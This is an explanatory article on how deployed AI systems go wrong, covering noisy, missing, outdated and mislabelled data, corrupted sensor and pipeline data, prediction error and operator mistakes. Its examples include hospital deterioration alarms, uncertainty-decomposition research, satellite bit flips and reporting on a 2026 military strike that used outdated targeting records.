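# Sources of error in deployed AI systems: uncertain data, corrupted data, prediction error and operator mistakes

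## The parts of a deployed AI system and the four sources of error

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model, the equipment and people that supply its data, the software that stores and moves those data, the rule that turns the model's output into an alert or an action, and the people who respond. Any of these can go wrong. The system's operational data, meaning the data it receives in use, may be uncertain or corrupted. The model may give a wrong answer to sound data. An operator may also make a mistake. An operator is anyone, other than the developers who trained the model, who configures, instructs, supervises or acts on the system, from a hospital's software team to a person typing questions into a chatbot.

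### A hospital alarm, from the reading to the response

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, often after hours of abnormal vital signs, and hospitals use warning scores to identify them early. Staff across the National Health Service in England use a score called NEWS2. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, it includes vital signs but not age, frailty or laboratory results. Newer scores are built with machine learning. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for adult wards. This score estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

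First, nurses and monitors measure heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, laboratories analyse blood, and the results go into the patient's electronic record. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* points out that on many wards the measurements used for a warning score are hours apart. Staff also often enter them late or inconsistently, which *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* links to the poor performance of such scores.

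In the next stage, storage and transfer, each new entry travels as a standard message to a cloud server, where software prepares 97 variables for the model. The software treats physiologically impossible values as missing. It fills gaps by carrying the last value forward, but does so for blood gas and lactate results for only 24 hours. The model, a large set of decision trees, then computes a probability, which the software rescales to a score from 0 to 100. Thresholds turn the score into a warning, with 93 or above counting as moderate risk and 97 or above as high risk. The software adds the score to the patient's record, where staff can read it and must decide whether to examine the patient. Churpek and colleagues caution that good prediction will improve outcomes only if it prompts lifesaving action at the bedside and the event was preventable.

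The steps before the model affect the result even when the model stays the same. For 162,335 hospital stays, Churpek and colleagues compared the scores a model computed live with those the same model computed later from the stored record. The live system produced 12% more scores, with a mean of 53 against 49. It also ranked patients slightly less well, with an area under the curve of 0.817 against 0.825, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that staff had corrected some values and backdated some vital signs in the meantime.

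Other hospitals arrange the parts differently. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for a paediatric intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The software pulled 550 variables from the record every 30 minutes, and when a request for data failed, it used the most recent copy it had. After each alert, it held back further alerts for that patient for 12 hours to spare staff from repeats. From January to April 2026, the team logged the alerts without showing them to clinicians, so this silent trial tested every part of the system except the clinicians' response.

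A language-model assistant has corresponding parts. Its inputs are prompts, retrieved documents and the results of software tools instead of vital signs. A filter or an approval step may take the place of the threshold, and a person or another program acts on the text it produces.

### Error, fault and failure

People use "error", "fault" and "failure" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, but computer engineers distinguish them. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and a failure as the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. If we extend these definitions to people as well as machines, an error is a wrong value or a wrong act,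 a fault is its cause, and a failure is the resulting harm or loss of service.

A fault can occur without an error, an error without a failure, and a failure without harm. Suppose the software that passes on temperatures mishandles readings in Fahrenheit. On a ward where every thermometer reports Celsius, this fault has no effect, and Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant. If a Fahrenheit thermometer is added, a wrong temperature enters the record, which is an error. The next reading may overwrite it before the model runs, or the patient's other readings may be abnormal enough to trigger the alarm anyway. The system fails only if the alarm doesn't sound for a patient who needs it. Even then, the patient may recover without help, in which case the service has failed but nobody has been harmed.

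The three terms also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A wrong reading is a failure of the thermometer to an engineer who repairs thermometers, but an external fault to the team that runs the alarm. Avižienis and colleagues describe how errors pass from one component to the next in this way. They also note that investigators often find several coexisting faults behind a failure, which is one reason it is hard to assign a single cause.

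In a silent failure, the system keeps producing plausible output and raises no alarm, unlike a failure that blanks the screen or turns on a warning light. The term can have a different meaning in the older literature, where Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.

### The four sources

Uncertain data are recorded as intended but are imprecise, incomplete, out of date or doubtfully labelled. For example, if a nurse counts a patient's breaths for fifteen seconds and multiplies by four, miscounting by one breath changes the recorded rate by four breaths a minute. This error matters for eCARTv5 because the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours was its most important variable.

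Data are corrupted when a fault or an intruder alters, loses, duplicates or replaces them. For example, a software fault might file one patient's readings under another patient's name. A check for impossible values would accept all of these readings, because each is an accurate measurement of the patient it came from.

A prediction error is a difference between the model's output and the true answer that remains when the input is sound. For example, a patient whose readings are all correct and up to date scores 60 at noon and is in intensive care by evening. These errors can also run in the same direction across many patients. When Churpek and colleagues checked eCARTv5's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, they found that patients with high scores deteriorated more often than the model predicted. Any such comparison needs a ground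 truth, the answer used to score an output, and the ground truth may be wrong too. In the eCARTv5 study, the researchers counted every direct transfer from ward to intensive care as deterioration, although they could not tell unexpected transfers from expected ones.

Operators can make mistakes both when setting up the system and when responding to its output. Staff may set the threshold at 97 when they meant 93, or a nurse may dismiss a correct alarm. Device safety specialists use the term "use error" for an act or omission by the operator that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the operator expected.

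Some cases sit near a border, and it helps to settle them by rule:

- An imprecise reading is uncertain data, because the record faithfully holds what the instrument or the nurse reported.
- A swapped patient record is corrupted data, however precise the readings in it.
- A reading that nobody took is a gap, and so uncertain data. A reading that somebody took and the network lost is corrupted data, though the model receives the same blank in both cases.
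- A nurse who types 18 for 81 corrupts the record. The fault behind corrupted data can be a human slip as well as a broken cable.
- A wrong threshold set by staff is an operator mistake. It is a setting of the system and tells the model nothing about the patient. Had the developer shipped the same number as the default, no operator would have erred.

The type of error in a single reading can also change as the reading moves through the system. For example, if a faulty monitor sends a heart rate of 800, that reading is corrupted data. The eCARTv5 software discards it as impossible and carries forward the previous value, which may be hours old, so the model now works from uncertain data. This is usually better than using the corrupted value, but it is still a problem if the patient's heart rate has risen since.

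### The Kläs and Vollmer scheme

The best-developed division of these sources for machine learning comes from a 2018 workshop paper by Michael Kläs and A. M. Vollmer. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) summarises that division as a three-layered onion.

Model fit, at the core, is the error the model makes under good conditions, which developers estimate from its mistakes on test data. Data quality, the next layer, is the additional uncertainty that comes from poor input. If a traffic-sign recogniser misreads 2% of clear images and 10% of images taken in rain (invented figures), the extra eight percentage points are due to data quality. Scope compliance, the outer layer, is the likelihood that the model is working within its application scope, the range of conditions for which its developers built and tested it. A recogniser tested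 on German signs is outside its scope on American roads. It can also end up outside its scope in Germany if the signs change and it isn't updated. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017.

The scheme is useful because one can estimate the layers separately and then combine them, as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains. The tool for this is the "uncertainty wrapper", software that surrounds a model without altering it. One part uses a decision tree to group incoming cases by quality and gives each group a cautious estimate of its error rate. Another part estimates the probability that a case is outside the scope. If that probability is *p* and the error rate inside the scope is *u*, the chance of a correct answer is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*), because nothing is guaranteed outside the scope. If *p*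 is 5% and *u* is 10%, the chance is at least 85.5%.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, tried the method on small neural networks that sort blood cells from 100 healthy donors. The wrapper's estimates improved when it took account of whether the network had labelled a cell as the target type, so the method carries over from cars to medicine. But the trial was undemanding, because all the samples came from within the intended scope. The researchers therefore built no scope model and did not test the outer layer. Experts sorted the cells by hand to provide the ground truth, and the paper notes that the results of this procedure depend on who does it.

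The scheme usefully divides one of the four sources, prediction error, into mistakes that a model makes in the conditions it was built for and mistakes that come from using it outside them. It groups uncertain and corrupted data together under data quality, which works better for blurred images than for swapped records, since swapped records look perfect by any measure of sharpness or completeness. It leaves out operator mistakes because it covers only the uncertainty in a model's output. If staff set a threshold wrongly or a nurse ignores a correct alarm, none of the three layers changes.

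Other schemes cover operator mistakes only in part. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts failures by whether an attacker intended them, and it also has no class for operator mistakes. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) lists 28 factors under input, processing and output, including harmful interaction between the system and people. *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) names the user as a source of error, but chiefly as someone who enters unexpected data. The older engineering tradition was more thorough. Avižienis and colleagues count operators' wrong settings, omissions and well-meant breaches of procedure as faults in their own right.

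### False alarms and missed cases

Whatever its source, a wrong yes-or-no output takes one of two forms. A false positive is an alarm for a patient who does not deteriorate, and a false negative is a missing alarm for one who does. The correct outputs are true positives and true negatives. Three ratios summarise the counts:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real cases that the system catches. Computer scientists call it recall.
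- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of alarms that are right. Computer scientists call it precision.

*MultiCardioNet* reviews an intensive-care model by Thiele and colleagues that used four vital signs to predict deterioration ten hours ahead. The model had a sensitivity of 0.853, meaning it caught about 85 of every 100 cases of deterioration, and a specificity of 0.667, meaning it raised a false alarm in about 33 of every 100 cases without deterioration.

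Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97, sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%, while positive predictive value rose from 9.0% to 14.2%. Converting these percentages into counts requires knowing how common deterioration is, so the table assumes, for illustration, 10,000 scores of which 100 precede a deterioration.

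| | Threshold 93 | Threshold 97 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 52 | 39 |
| False negatives | 48 | 61 |
| False positives | 524 | 233 |
| True negatives | 9,376 | 9,667 |
| Specificity | 94.7% | 97.6% |

Even with a specificity of nearly 95%, ten alarms in eleven are false, because far more patients stay stable than deteriorate. The Philadelphia alarm had the same problem, with 4% of its alerts followed by a critical event 1 to 24 hours later. Sensitivity can also be lower in live use than in testing. The threshold Tweedy and colleagues used had caught 80% of events in older records but caught 73% in live use.

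Because of this trade-off, whether a threshold is wrong depends on why the hospital chose it. A hospital that chooses 97 because its nurses cannot answer 576 alarms has accepted more missed patients in exchange for fewer interruptions, so those misses are not operator mistakes. They would be operator mistakes if the staff had entered 97 believing it would catch as many patients as 93.

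## Uncertain data: noise, gaps, outdated records and unreliable labels

Even a well-chosen threshold produces wrong alarms when the readings behind a score are imprecise, missing or old. Checks for impossible values rarely catch such data, because the values were recorded as intended and look normal. Wrong labels distort measurements of how well the model performs.

### Noise

Noise is random variation in a measurement around its true value. Its usual measure is the standard deviation, σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within one σ of the truth. For a model that computes an output *f* from several inputs *x*, engineers estimate the noise in the output with the propagation formula:

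Var(*f*) ≈ Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*)² σ²

Var(*f*) is the variance of the output, the square of its standard deviation. The term ∂*f*/∂*x* is how much the output changes per unit increase in one input, *x*. An input therefore adds a lot of noise if its readings vary widely or the model is sensitive to it.

A hypothetical score adds half the heart rate to twice the breathing rate. If the readings have a standard deviation of 4 for heart rate and 3 for breathing rate, the score's variance is (0.5² × 4²) + (2² × 3²) = 4 + 36 = 40, and its standard deviation is 6.3 points. Breathing rate accounts for 90% of the variance even though its readings vary less, so a hospital would gain more from better breath counts than from better heart monitors.

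The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the two errors always rise and fall together, their contributions add directly, and the standard deviation becomes 2 + 6 = 8 points. Averaging *n* readings divides independent noise by √*n*, so four readings halve it. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share, such as the offset of a badly calibrated scale.

The formula also assumes that the output changes smoothly, but the outputs of decision trees like those in eCARTv5 change in steps. Kläs describes an alternative called forward uncertainty propagation, in which analysts replace each input with a probability distribution, run the model on many values drawn from it and examine the spread of the outputs. The method suits structured data from sensors with known measurement errors, though its computing time may limit its use in design-stage analysis.

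Noise matters most for cases near a threshold. Suppose the true value is 48, the limit is 50 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The limit is one standard deviation away, so a reading wrongly crosses it 16% of the time. A better instrument, with a standard deviation of 1, reduces this to 2%. With the original instrument, readings cross the limit 31% of the time when the true value is 49, but only about once in 740 readings when it is 44. An average error rate over all patients does not show this difference.

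Noise also produces more false alarms than misses when most people are on the safe side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 50, and 1,000 patients have a true value of 48 while 10 have a true value of 52. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 pushes about 159 of the patients at 48 over the limit and one or two of those at 52 under it.

Some ways of preparing data turn random noise into a consistent error. eCARTv5, for example, uses the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, which tends to be a reading with a large upward error. If the true rate is constant and the measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 2 breaths per minute, the highest of 6 readings is on average about 2.5 breaths per minute above the truth, and the highest of 24 is about 3.9 above it. A model can learn to allow for this if its training data came from wards that measured equally often, but the same patient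 would seem sicker on a ward that measures more often.

A model may also lack the information needed to recognise a noisy input. Kläs points out that knowing an image has low resolution doesn't help a model identify the object in it, so many training methods discard this information. The information would still help estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, which is one reason to estimate uncertainty with a separate model.

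### Missing values

The right way to handle a gap depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians use three categories, which go back to work by Donald Rubin in 1976:

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. For example, the laboratory's analyser is out of service for an afternoon and nobody runs the test.
- **Missing at random.** The chance of a gap depends only on information in the record. For example, nurses may count breaths less often in younger patients. If gaps among patients of the same age are unrelated to their breathing rates, an analyst can estimate the missing rates from other patients of that age.
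- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. For example, a doctor orders a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, because a patient looks grey, but doesn't write down the patient's colour.

Values missing not at random can mislead badly. Suppose 20 of 100 patients look ill and have an average lactate of 4, while the other 80 look well and have an average of 1. If doctors test only the 20 who look ill, the recorded average is 4, but the true average is 1.6. Software that fills the gaps with the recorded average would make 80 healthy patients look ill. An analyst usually can't tell from the record alone whether values are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values.

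The absence of a test order therefore indicates that no doctor saw a reason to order the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, the presence of an order was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. They could compare the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and for 118 of those the timing predicted survival better.

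Developers can use missing test results as information by giving the model an extra input that records whether a test took place. The model then partly predicts what doctors already suspect, so an alarm that sounds because a doctor ordered a lactate test gives that doctor little new information. The input also stops being useful if the hospital starts testing everyone on admission.

Filling gaps with the last known value, as the eCARTv5 software does, hides the gaps from the model unless it also receives the age of each value. Without the age, the model's input is the same for a heart rate of 80 recorded five minutes ago as for one recorded seven hours ago.

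A model's poor results alone don't show that missing data caused them. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, discusses a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. The model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine, and Santoro attributes this to late and incomplete records rather than to the model. But a poor model working from complete records could miss just as many.

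### Outdated records and the Minab strike

An outdated record was correct at first but became wrong when the thing it describes changed. Repeating a noisy measurement reveals the scatter, but rereading an outdated record doesn't reveal the error because the answer is the same each time. The risk of error grows with the record's age. For example, if 2% of buildings changed use each year (an invented rate), about 13% of seven-year-old records of building use would be wrong.

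On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths.

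The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. According to people briefed on the investigation, officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, set the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as a military target. The building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reports that a source also described the outdated coordinates to the Associated Press. Reuters (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear how the old data came to be used.

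Later reporting partly explained this. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and entered a remark in 2019. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, and the project to replace it is years late.

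Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

AI was involved through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs for targeting and command. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with its classification uncorrected and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours. The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it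 to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New York Times reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

The evidence about AI is weaker than the evidence about the old data. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. The later claim of over-reliance comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Pentagon officials intended to delay the investigation's report until after the elections at the earliest. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted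 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also doesn't establish that Maven malfunctioned. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed in the war as a whole.

Outdated targeting data caused similar disasters long before AI. The New York Times reports that in 1999 old maps and poor intelligence work led the CIA to mistake the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Software like Maven can change how many old records reach commanders in a day and how long anyone has to question each one. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in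 the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

### Wrong labels

A label is the answer someone attaches to a case so that developers can use it to train or score a model. When labels serve as the ground truth for a test, their errors become errors in the reported accuracy.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, and 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time). It appears to be 90.5% accurate, and half of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. Even a perfect model would score only 95%. If *e* is the share of wrong labels, the true accuracy is (apparent accuracy − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*), which here is (0.905 − 0.05) ÷ 0.9 = 0.95.

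This correction fails if the model and the labellers tend to make the same mistakes. A model trained on labels from the same people may learn their mistakes. If it reproduced all of them, it would score 100% while being right 95% of the time, and it would rank above a perfect model.

Label errors do more damage when the condition is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients deteriorate and 5% of labels are wrong in each group. The labels would correctly mark 95 of the 100 but also mark 495 stable patients as deteriorating. A perfect model would flag only the 100 real cases, which include 95 of the 590 patients labelled as deteriorating, so its apparent sensitivity would be 16%. In practice, label errors are often mostly of one type. For example, the eCARTv5 researchers counted every direct transfer to intensive care as deterioration, which could mislabel a planned transfer but not a patient who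 died on the ward.

Errors are common in widely used test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten test sets and paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck questions from a popular multiple-choice test for language models. They estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If two models both score around 93% on a test where 6% of the answers are wrong, a one-point gap between them may come from errors in the answer key.

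Some labels are doubtful because the case is ambiguous. A photograph may show both a desk and a computer, and two doctors may disagree about a faint shadow on an X-ray. A single label hides this ambiguity, so some researchers collect several labels for each case and measure the ambiguity by how much the labels differ.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, as with an ambiguous X-ray. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when an X-ray shows a disease that was absent from the training data.

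The distinction matters because more training examples should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more examples of the same kind leave aleatoric uncertainty in place. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty can also be reduced by measuring something new about each case. A blood test, for example, might settle a diagnosis that an X-ray can't. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is random to most observers but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric therefore depends on which facts the analysis includes.

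A common way to estimate both types is to train an ensemble, a group of models that differ in their random starting points or training data, and compare their predictions. The comparison uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines total uncertainty as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic part is the remainder, which is large when the models are individually confident but disagree.

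The table applies this to an ensemble of two models that each give the probability that a patient will deteriorate.

| The two predictions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The last row shows that the method can miss an outdated record. If both models receive the record and it looks normal, they may both be confident and agree, so neither estimate gives a warning. An ensemble can detect uncertain data only if the input contains some sign of the uncertainty, such as blur in an image or the date of a record.

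### Can the two be separated?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether such calculations separate the two types. They reimplemented nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty and ran them on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, produce a range of predictions from which one can calculate an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, the two parts carried almost the same information for all twelve methods, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both parts put the images in exactly the same order.

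Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45 under one of the two formulas they tested. They also found a pair of methods with a correlation of only 0.15. One, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an image is from the training data and was the best at detecting distorted images. The other was an ordinary network, whose uncertainty tracked disagreement among human labellers about as well as most methods. This suggests that the two types of uncertainty can be separated by using a different method for each. But the Mahalanobis method had been trained on distortions of the same severity as in the test, and it lost its advantage when the severity changed.

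Other researchers object to the categories. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two concepts, so they talk past each other. *Position* (2025), which concerns language-model agents, recommends starting from a practical task, such as deciding when a model should decline to answer, and choosing the uncertainty estimate that works best for that task. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a proof that the usual definitions can conflict. For example, a hidden switch might have two equally likely positions and no effect on anything in the routine data. Under the entropy formula, the model has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about the switch. More data is supposed to remove epistemic uncertainty, but no amount of routine data reduces it here. Looking at the switch once removes it completely.

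Defenders of the distinction have replied in two ways, and the first is to dispute the test. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that a good estimate must follow its own type of uncertainty and ignore the other type, except for whatever the two truly share. A method that reports total uncertainty twice could pass a test of the first condition alone. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a proof that where noise and difficulty occur together, valid estimates must be highly correlated, so a high correlation doesn't by itself show failure. This is a fair objection to judging methods by correlation alone, but it is a less convincing defence of the ImageNet results, where the correlations were far above the 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues could attribute to the images. The work cited in *Not Just How Much, But Where* also found that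 no current method fully met both conditions.

The other reply is to build models that separate the two types of uncertainty by design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict its own errors and another to predict ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses a similar design, and its aleatoric estimates had a correlation of 0.785 with disagreement among labellers on one dataset. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) presents a method that guarantees that the aleatoric estimate matches the true average ambiguity over groups of similar predictions. But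 the method needs several independent labels for each case, and the amount of data required grows quickly with the number of possible answers. These results suggest that separation works best when developers collect direct evidence of ambiguity, which most hospitals and companies don't have for their operational data.

A problem with all of these tests is that nobody knows the true amount of each type of uncertainty in real data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, addressed this by taking real inputs from 13 datasets and generating artificial answers from known formulas, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty. When the error is measured as a squared difference, their total has three parts:

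total = noise variance + variance among the plausible true answers + (best available prediction − model's prediction)²

The noise variance is aleatoric, and the other two parts are epistemic. Suppose the noise variance is 4, the variance among plausible answers is 1, and the model's prediction is 3 units from the best available one. The epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 3² = 10, and the total uncertainty is 14. A method that measures only the variance among plausible answers would give an epistemic uncertainty of 1 instead of 10.

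Most of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested followed the variance among plausible answers more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they missed consistent errors in the model's predictions. In an ensemble, this can happen when every member makes the same wrong assumption. The two most accurate methods used Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for describing a range of plausible curves. This shows that some methods can approximately separate epistemic uncertainty from noise in the data under controlled conditions, but the tests used numerical tables with artificial answers, and real images or hospital records may behave differently.

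*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes how the epistemic estimate can shrink towards zero as a network grows. A low estimate may then reflect the network's size more than how much it has learned. For a team deciding whether to buy better sensors or collect more training data, direct measurements are safer evidence than an ensemble's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Two nurses can count the same patient's breaths to measure the noise, and several doctors can label the same X-rays to measure the ambiguity.

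## Corrupted data: faults in sensors, pipelines and hardware

Having two nurses count the same breaths can reveal noise, but it can't reveal a fault that changes the number after they have entered it. Such faults can occur anywhere between the sensor and the model's output. Engineers look for them with four kinds of check:

- A schema check tests the structure of the data, such as whether every column is present, holds the right type of value and appears only once.
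- A range check tests whether each value lies between set limits, such as 20 and 300 for a heart rate.
- A checksum is a number that the sender computes from the data and the receiver computes again. If a message contains 72, 18 and 37, a simple checksum is their sum, 127. If a fault turns the 18 into 81 on the way, the receiver gets 190 and rejects the message. Real checksums use formulas that also detect values that have swapped places, which a sum can't.
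- Repeated computation means doing the same calculation twice and comparing the results.

A checksum can detect only errors introduced after the software computes it. If a nurse types 81 instead of 18, the software computes the checksum from the wrong number, and the message passes the check.

### Sensors

A stuck sensor is harder to notice than a dead one. A temperature probe might report 36.8 °C every minute for six hours. The value is normal, so it passes a range check, and a repeat reading gives the same result. The lack of variation suggests a fault, since a working probe's readings usually fluctuate slightly. Software can raise an alert after a set number of identical readings, but that number must suit the instrument, because a probe that rounds to whole degrees may correctly report 37 all day.

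A miscalibrated sensor still responds to changes but reports them on the wrong scale:

reading = gain × true value + offset

A correct sensor has a gain of 1 and an offset of 0. If a fault changes the gain of a blood-pressure monitor to 0.9, a pressure of 100 reads as 90 and a pressure of 180 reads as 162. Both values pass a range check, and the readings rise and fall with the patient's actual pressure. Staff can find the error only by comparing the monitor with another instrument or a known reference.

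Space telescopes provide well-documented examples, although they are not AI systems. *Planck early results. III* (2011) describes a fault on Planck, a satellite that mapped the oldest light in the universe. From August 2009, the signal in one channel occasionally jumped, and engineers traced the jumps to single flipped bits in the setting that controlled the gain. Some jumps were easy to see because they exceeded the instrument's range. A flip that changed the gain by a few per cent would have been much harder to notice.

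Faults can also leave artefacts in images. *On-Orbit Performance of the Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager Instrument* (2018) describes bit flips in the camera electronics of a solar telescope. Some flips corrupted the tables that define which part of each image to keep, which garbled the images. Others corrupted the compression tables, which changed some pixel values to others. Engineers could reconstruct the garbled images, sometimes with rows missing, but generally couldn't repair the altered pixels because nothing marked them as wrong.

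The telescope detects these faults with a parity check, a simple checksum that records whether a table contains an odd or even number of 1s. The check catches one flipped bit but misses two, because the second flip restores the parity. It works because engineers know in advance what the tables should contain. No checksum can detect a fault that occurs as the camera takes a picture of the Sun, because nobody knows beforehand what that picture should contain.

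### Corruption benchmarks

Since engineers can't catch every bad image, they also measure how well a model performs on them. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), it applies 19 kinds of distortion to the whole ImageNet validation set at five levels of severity. The distortions fall into four groups, which are random noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Researchers usually score models on 15 of the distortions. *BIRD* (2025) uses the other four, one from each group, to test whether a model trained to resist the 15 also resists distortions it wasn't trained on.

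The usual score is the mean corruption error. For each distortion, researchers average the model's error rate over the five severities and divide that average by AlexNet's, an early image-recognition network. They then average these ratios over the 15 distortions. If a model gets 30% of foggy images wrong and AlexNet gets 75% wrong, the model's corruption error for fog is 30 ÷ 75 = 40%. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest distortions from dominating the average.

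A model can have a low corruption error and still lose considerable accuracy on distorted images. For example, one model might get 10% of clean images and 30% of foggy images wrong, while another gets 25% and 35% wrong. The first has the lower corruption error but loses twice as much accuracy in fog. Researchers therefore report accuracy on clean images alongside the corruption error.

Later benchmarks cover more distortions and tasks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests models on eight datasets. These include one with 10 further distortions, one with 12 that imitate three-dimensional effects, and others that test how well models locate objects in corrupted street scenes and other photographs.

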